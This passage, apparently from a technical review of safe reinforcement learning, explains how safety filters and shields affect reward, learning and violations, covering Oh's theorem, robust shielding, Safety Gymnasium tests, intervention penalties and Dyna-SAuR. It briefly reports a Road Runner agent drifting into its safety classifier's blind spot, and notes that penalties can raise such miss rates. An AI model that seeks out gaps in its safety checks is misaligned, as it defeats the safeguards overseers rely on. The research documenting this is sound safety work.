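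The size of the area a filter wrongly blocks is a poor predictor of how much reward the policy loses. Blocking one doorway can halve the reward, while blocking a large field that no good route crosses doesn't reduce it. Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, but their theorem doesn't bound the loss from a filter that is almost perfect.

Blocking the corridor can be reasonable, since the filter has to act on uncertain knowledge. If the corridor has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the penalty for a crash is 100, the expected reward for one trip through it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so the long way is better. But one trip would also show whether the corridor is safe. Over 100 deliveries, a robot that tests the corridor once and then takes the better route collects an average reward of about 940, compared with 500 for one that never tests it. A filter that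 judges each action separately ignores this benefit. If the penalty for a crash is 10,000, however, the test is no longer worthwhile.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does limit the reward that a cautious learned shield can cost. If the learned intervals contain the true probabilities and the software computes the shield exactly, one version of the bound is

lost reward ≤ 2B × ηH ÷ (κ + ηH)

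B is the largest possible size of the total reward, and η is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any probabilities the intervals allow. H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the agent either fails or reaches a region where it can no longer fail. κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement even in the worst case. With B = 10, H = 50 and κ = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of up to 10 when η is 0.001 and up to 1.8 when η is 0.0001. Reaching the smaller error could require hundreds of millions of samples of a single action, so the bound is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting the loss. Uncertainty does the most harm in tasks where even the safest policy only narrowly meets the safety limit.

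The shield also avoids the problem in Heck and colleagues' two-room example, where no ordinary shield could allow every acceptable policy. With each action, the policy has to output how much of the permitted risk it reserves for each possible next state. Under the limit of 0.5, it could reserve a risk of 1 for one room and 0 for the other, and the shield would then block the fatal door only in the room with a reserved risk of 0.

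In simulations with up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state, reward rose with the number of samples and came close to the reward under a shield that used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pacman, the software couldn't construct a shield that met the safety limit when there were too few samples. Shields based on point estimates often allowed good rewards with few samples but frequently failed to provide the required level of safety.

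### When the filter makes mistakes or changes

If the filter passes some unsafe actions, the safety step of the proof fails, but the convergence step can still hold. If it does, the algorithm finds the best policy the filter allows, including any unsafe actions that earn extra reward. The Road Runner agent, for example, drifted into its classifier's blind spot, and a better learning algorithm would have found that blind spot sooner.

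The convergence step no longer holds if the filter changes during training, because the same proposed action can have a different result after an update. The temporary drops in reward after shield updates are an example. An engineer can keep the filter fixed long enough for the policy to adapt, but the policy has to adapt again after every update.

The filter's rule must also depend only on the current state and the proposed action. Cao and Bansal's robot filter becomes more cautious after prediction errors, so it may allow an action and then block it in the same state a minute later. Including the filter's internal values in the state given to the policy would meet this requirement.

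### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety problems. In *Goal*, a small two-wheeled car drives to a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In *Circle*, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall around it.

They first trained a fallback policy and a safety value, and built two filters from them. The *value-based* filter allows a proposed action if the learned safety value is high enough. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the simulated car stops without a violation. A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so this check doesn't depend on the accuracy of the learned value.

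The researchers compared both filters with two methods without a filter. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with each episode ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep violations below a set limit on average. They trained each method five times.

| | Goal, 100,000 steps | Circle, 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
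| Rollout-based filter: violations | None | None |
| Value-based filter: violations | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO |
| Most violations | CPO | SAC |
| Final reward | Both filters about equal to SAC, CPO much lower | Rollout-based filter clearly highest, CPO very low |

CPO matched the others on Goal after much longer training, and on Circle it reached about the same reward as SAC and the value-based filter.

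The filter must have raised the reward on Circle by making a good policy easier to find, not by making a better one possible, because SAC could have learned any safe policy without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed led unfiltered agents into the wall, while the rollout-based filter kept the car on productive paths. The filter sped up learning less on Goal, where many direct routes avoid the obstacles anyway.

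Neither filter was perfect, so these results are encouraging for filters that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. However, the violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Training the safety policy took another 2 million simulated steps, 20 times the number allotted to Goal. The researchers also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several values and comparing rewards and violations. They knew the failure set, so the tests don't measure the effect of learning the wrong constraint.

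### Which action gets the credit

When the filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to credit the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. For example, a robot near a wall can choose a speed from 0 to 10 centimetres per second, and the filter's limit is 5. If the policy proposes 9, the filter executes 5, and the algorithm has to credit the reward to one of those two speeds.

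*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that which action to record depends on the algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns only from its current policy's choices, so it has to record 9, the action the policy proposed, rather than 5, the filter's replacement. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions chosen by any source, so it can record either. If it records 5, it treats the filter's action as an expert demonstration. The record then describes the effect of 5 accurately but omits the proposal of 9, so it doesn't discourage the policy from proposing 9 again.

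A mask lets the policy choose only from allowed actions, so the filter never has to replace its choice. The Q-learning agent in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes the allowed action with the highest estimated value. Masking is easy with a short list of actions but harder with continuous ones.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to place a filter on continuous actions. The filter can be part of the environment, as in Oh's theorem, or it can be the last layer of the policy, in which case the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both arrangements. The learning steps are also identical for one common family of algorithms, which choose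 actions at random from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states.

### Why the learning signal goes flat

Both arrangements suffer from *action aliasing*, in which many proposals lead to the same executed action. Suppose the best speed for the robot is 4, and executing a speed u is worth −(u − 4)². Without a filter, a proposal of 9 is worth −25 and a proposal of 8 is worth −16, so the policy can improve by proposing a lower speed. With the filter, proposals of 6, 8 and 9 all become 5 and are all worth −1. Because the value is flat across these proposals, a policy that learns by following its slope can stay at 9, although 4 would be better and safe.

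This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only carries over convergence guarantees that the algorithm already has. An algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for every action would eventually learn that 4 is better than 9, but one that makes small changes to a neural network may never get from 9 to 4.

When the filter is part of the environment, a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, has to learn the flat region from data. Its errors can by chance leave a slope that helps the policy. When the filter is the policy's last layer, the slope is exactly zero, because a small change in the proposed speed, such as from 9 to 8.9, doesn't change the executed speed. With two controls, the policy can still learn to move along the boundary of the allowed set, but not back towards it. At a corner, even movement along the boundary may produce no signal.

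Markgraf and colleagues used a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building heating to compare a filter in the environment with one inside the policy. They trained each version seven times with TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one action per state. Without any remedy, the filter in the environment performed clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the filter inside the policy did slightly better. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

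### Penalising interventions

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action:

new reward = reward − w × (proposed action − executed action)²

When w is 1, the robot gets a penalty of 16 for proposing 9, a penalty of 9 for proposing 8, and no penalty for proposing 5. This restores the slope, which moves the policy down to 5. The ordinary reward then moves it to 4.

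In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the reward that the executed actions can earn, because a policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the allowed actions directly. This is harder for a policy whose proposals vary randomly. If the robot's proposals vary around the limit of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, half of them exceed it and the average penalty is 0.5w. The policy can reduce the average penalty by aiming further below the limit, even where the best actions are close to it.

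This may explain why penalties helped in some of Markgraf's tasks but not others. With A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions with some randomness, penalties greatly improved results on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, where safe behaviour also performs well. They slightly worsened results on the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. A heavy penalty also badly hurt TD3 on the pendulum when the filter was treated as part of the environment.

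When the filter is inside the policy, changing the reward doesn't restore the missing slope, so the penalty has to be added directly to the policy's training objective. Penalising only the current correction moves proposals only as far as the edge of the allowed set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic to predict future corrections, which can move proposals further inside. The second critic worked better than the simpler penalty in the two balancing tasks and the heating task, but worse in navigation. With one remedy or the other, putting the filter inside the policy matched or beat putting it in the environment with a penalty on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

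Penalties also copy the filter's mistakes into the policy. Suppose a penalty subtracts 2 from the delivery robot's reward whenever it proposes the wrongly blocked corridor. That proposal then earns 3 and the long way earns 5, so the policy stops proposing the corridor. If the engineer later corrects the filter, the robot may keep taking the long way because its policy no longer proposes the corridor. Without the penalty, both proposals earn 5 before the correction, so the policy has no reason to abandon the corridor and might discover its true value soon after the filter is corrected.

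### Dependence on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter gets no feedback on what its unsafe proposals would have done. If the filter lowers a proposed 9 to 5, a robot that proposes 9 earns the same reward as one that proposes 5, but only while the filter is on.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this with a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Their filter plans 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest correction that leaves a safe path. The filtered agents also started every episode in a safe state and received a penalty for corrections. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The maximum reward was 250.

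| Training | Reward with the filter | Reward without the filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

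With a penalty weight of 1, the policy earned the highest reward with the filter but lost 85 per cent of it when the researchers removed the filter. A weight of 10 ended this dependence on average and reduced the reward only slightly, although the results without the filter varied widely. Without the filter, all the policies violated the constraints, even those with the heaviest penalty.

Adding a filter to policies trained without one reduced their reward. Part of that loss was unavoidable because the permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure-of-eight path, so following the path exactly meant leaving the permitted area. Training with the filter recovered some of the loss, but the gain over the better unfiltered version was only 3.8 points, while results within each version had a standard deviation of about 14.

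The benefits during training were much larger. Agents trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final reward in a tenth as many training steps as standard agents. Each step took about five times as long to compute when the penalty was also included. The few remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter relax its constraints slightly when no solution existed.

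On a real quadrotor, after training in simulation, the best filtered version scored 316.1 out of 375. The version trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5, and the one trained with a penalty of 1 per violation scored 311.7. The filtered version chattered less than the version with neither, but more than the penalized one. The penalty therefore provided most of the improvement in flight, but the penalized version committed far more violations during training than the filtered one.

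A policy's dependence on its filter matters even if nobody intends to remove the filter, because filters miss some violations. If a policy proposes an unsafe action in 20 per cent of steps and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them, a violation occurs about every 5,000 steps. If penalties cut unsafe proposals to 1 per cent of steps and the miss rate stays the same, a violation occurs about every 100,000 steps. The miss rate would probably rise, as it did in Road Runner, where the agent also received a penalty for every blocked action.

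### Learning the filter and the policy together

In Oh's experiments, the filter was finished before the policy started learning. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, describe Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains both in turns. The designer supplies the failure set and some initial data, and the software learns the dynamics. Each round has three stages:

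1. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state from all the data collected so far.
2. The filter learns inside this model. It earns 1 for every step that avoids both failure and predictions with high epistemic uncertainty, and receives a large penalty when it doesn't. A further term discourages it from blocking more than necessary.
3. The policy learns behind the filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment, with a penalty for corrections. The new data go into the next round's model.

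UNISafe also treats uncertain predictions as failures. As the model improves, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter becomes less restrictive.

The method records both the action the policy proposes and the one the filter executes. The policy learns from the proposed action, and the dynamics model learns from the executed one. If the policy proposes full throttle and the filter executes half, a dynamics model trained on full throttle would underestimate the engine's power.

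The filter draws a straight boundary through the space of actions and moves the proposal to the nearest point on the allowed side. For a cart whose motor can push with any force from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the filter outputs a number u. The sign of u gives the allowed direction, and its size determines how much the filter blocks. For positive u, the rule is

allowed force ≥ 2u − 1

With u at 0.25, the filter allows any force of at least −0.5, so it changes a proposal of −0.9 to −0.5. With u at 0.75, it allows only forces of at least 0.5. Every value of u between 0 and 1 leaves some actions allowed and some blocked. An earlier method let the network choose the boundary's direction and position freely. When Eisele and colleagues used that method in their system, the system couldn't learn a reliable filter that still allowed high rewards.

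Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of the permitted area, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten runs per task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods. On the cart, it had at most one failure per run and earned more reward than the two methods that also tried to avoid failures. On the walker, it earned about as much as the better of those two. A similar method with no safety mechanism earned more on both tasks. The failure counts exclude any in the initial data. The two other methods that tried to avoid failures couldn't use these data, so they took an equal number of uncounted practice steps.

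Oh's argument applies to each round separately, because the filter stays fixed while the policy learns. The policy therefore faces a stable process and can perform as well as that round's filter allows, but no better. Eisele and colleagues also retrain the filter and policy from scratch in every round to keep them from getting stuck on poor solutions. This should stop the policy from carrying over behavior it learned under an earlier, stricter filter, but it takes a lot of computation.

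The region the filter allows can grow only where the policy collects new data. On the cart task, the initial data were far from the goal, and the region the model could predict grew until the cart could reach it. Data from the edge of that region presumably reduced the uncertainty just beyond it. On the walker, performance soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't yet expand this region efficiently in systems with many dimensions. The policy goes to the edge only if there is reward there, so a wrongly blocked area can stay blocked, as with the untried bridge. Eisele and colleagues suggest deliberately sending the agent where new data would improve the model most. That would bring the agent closer to the edge of what the model can predict, where the filter is most likely to be wrong.
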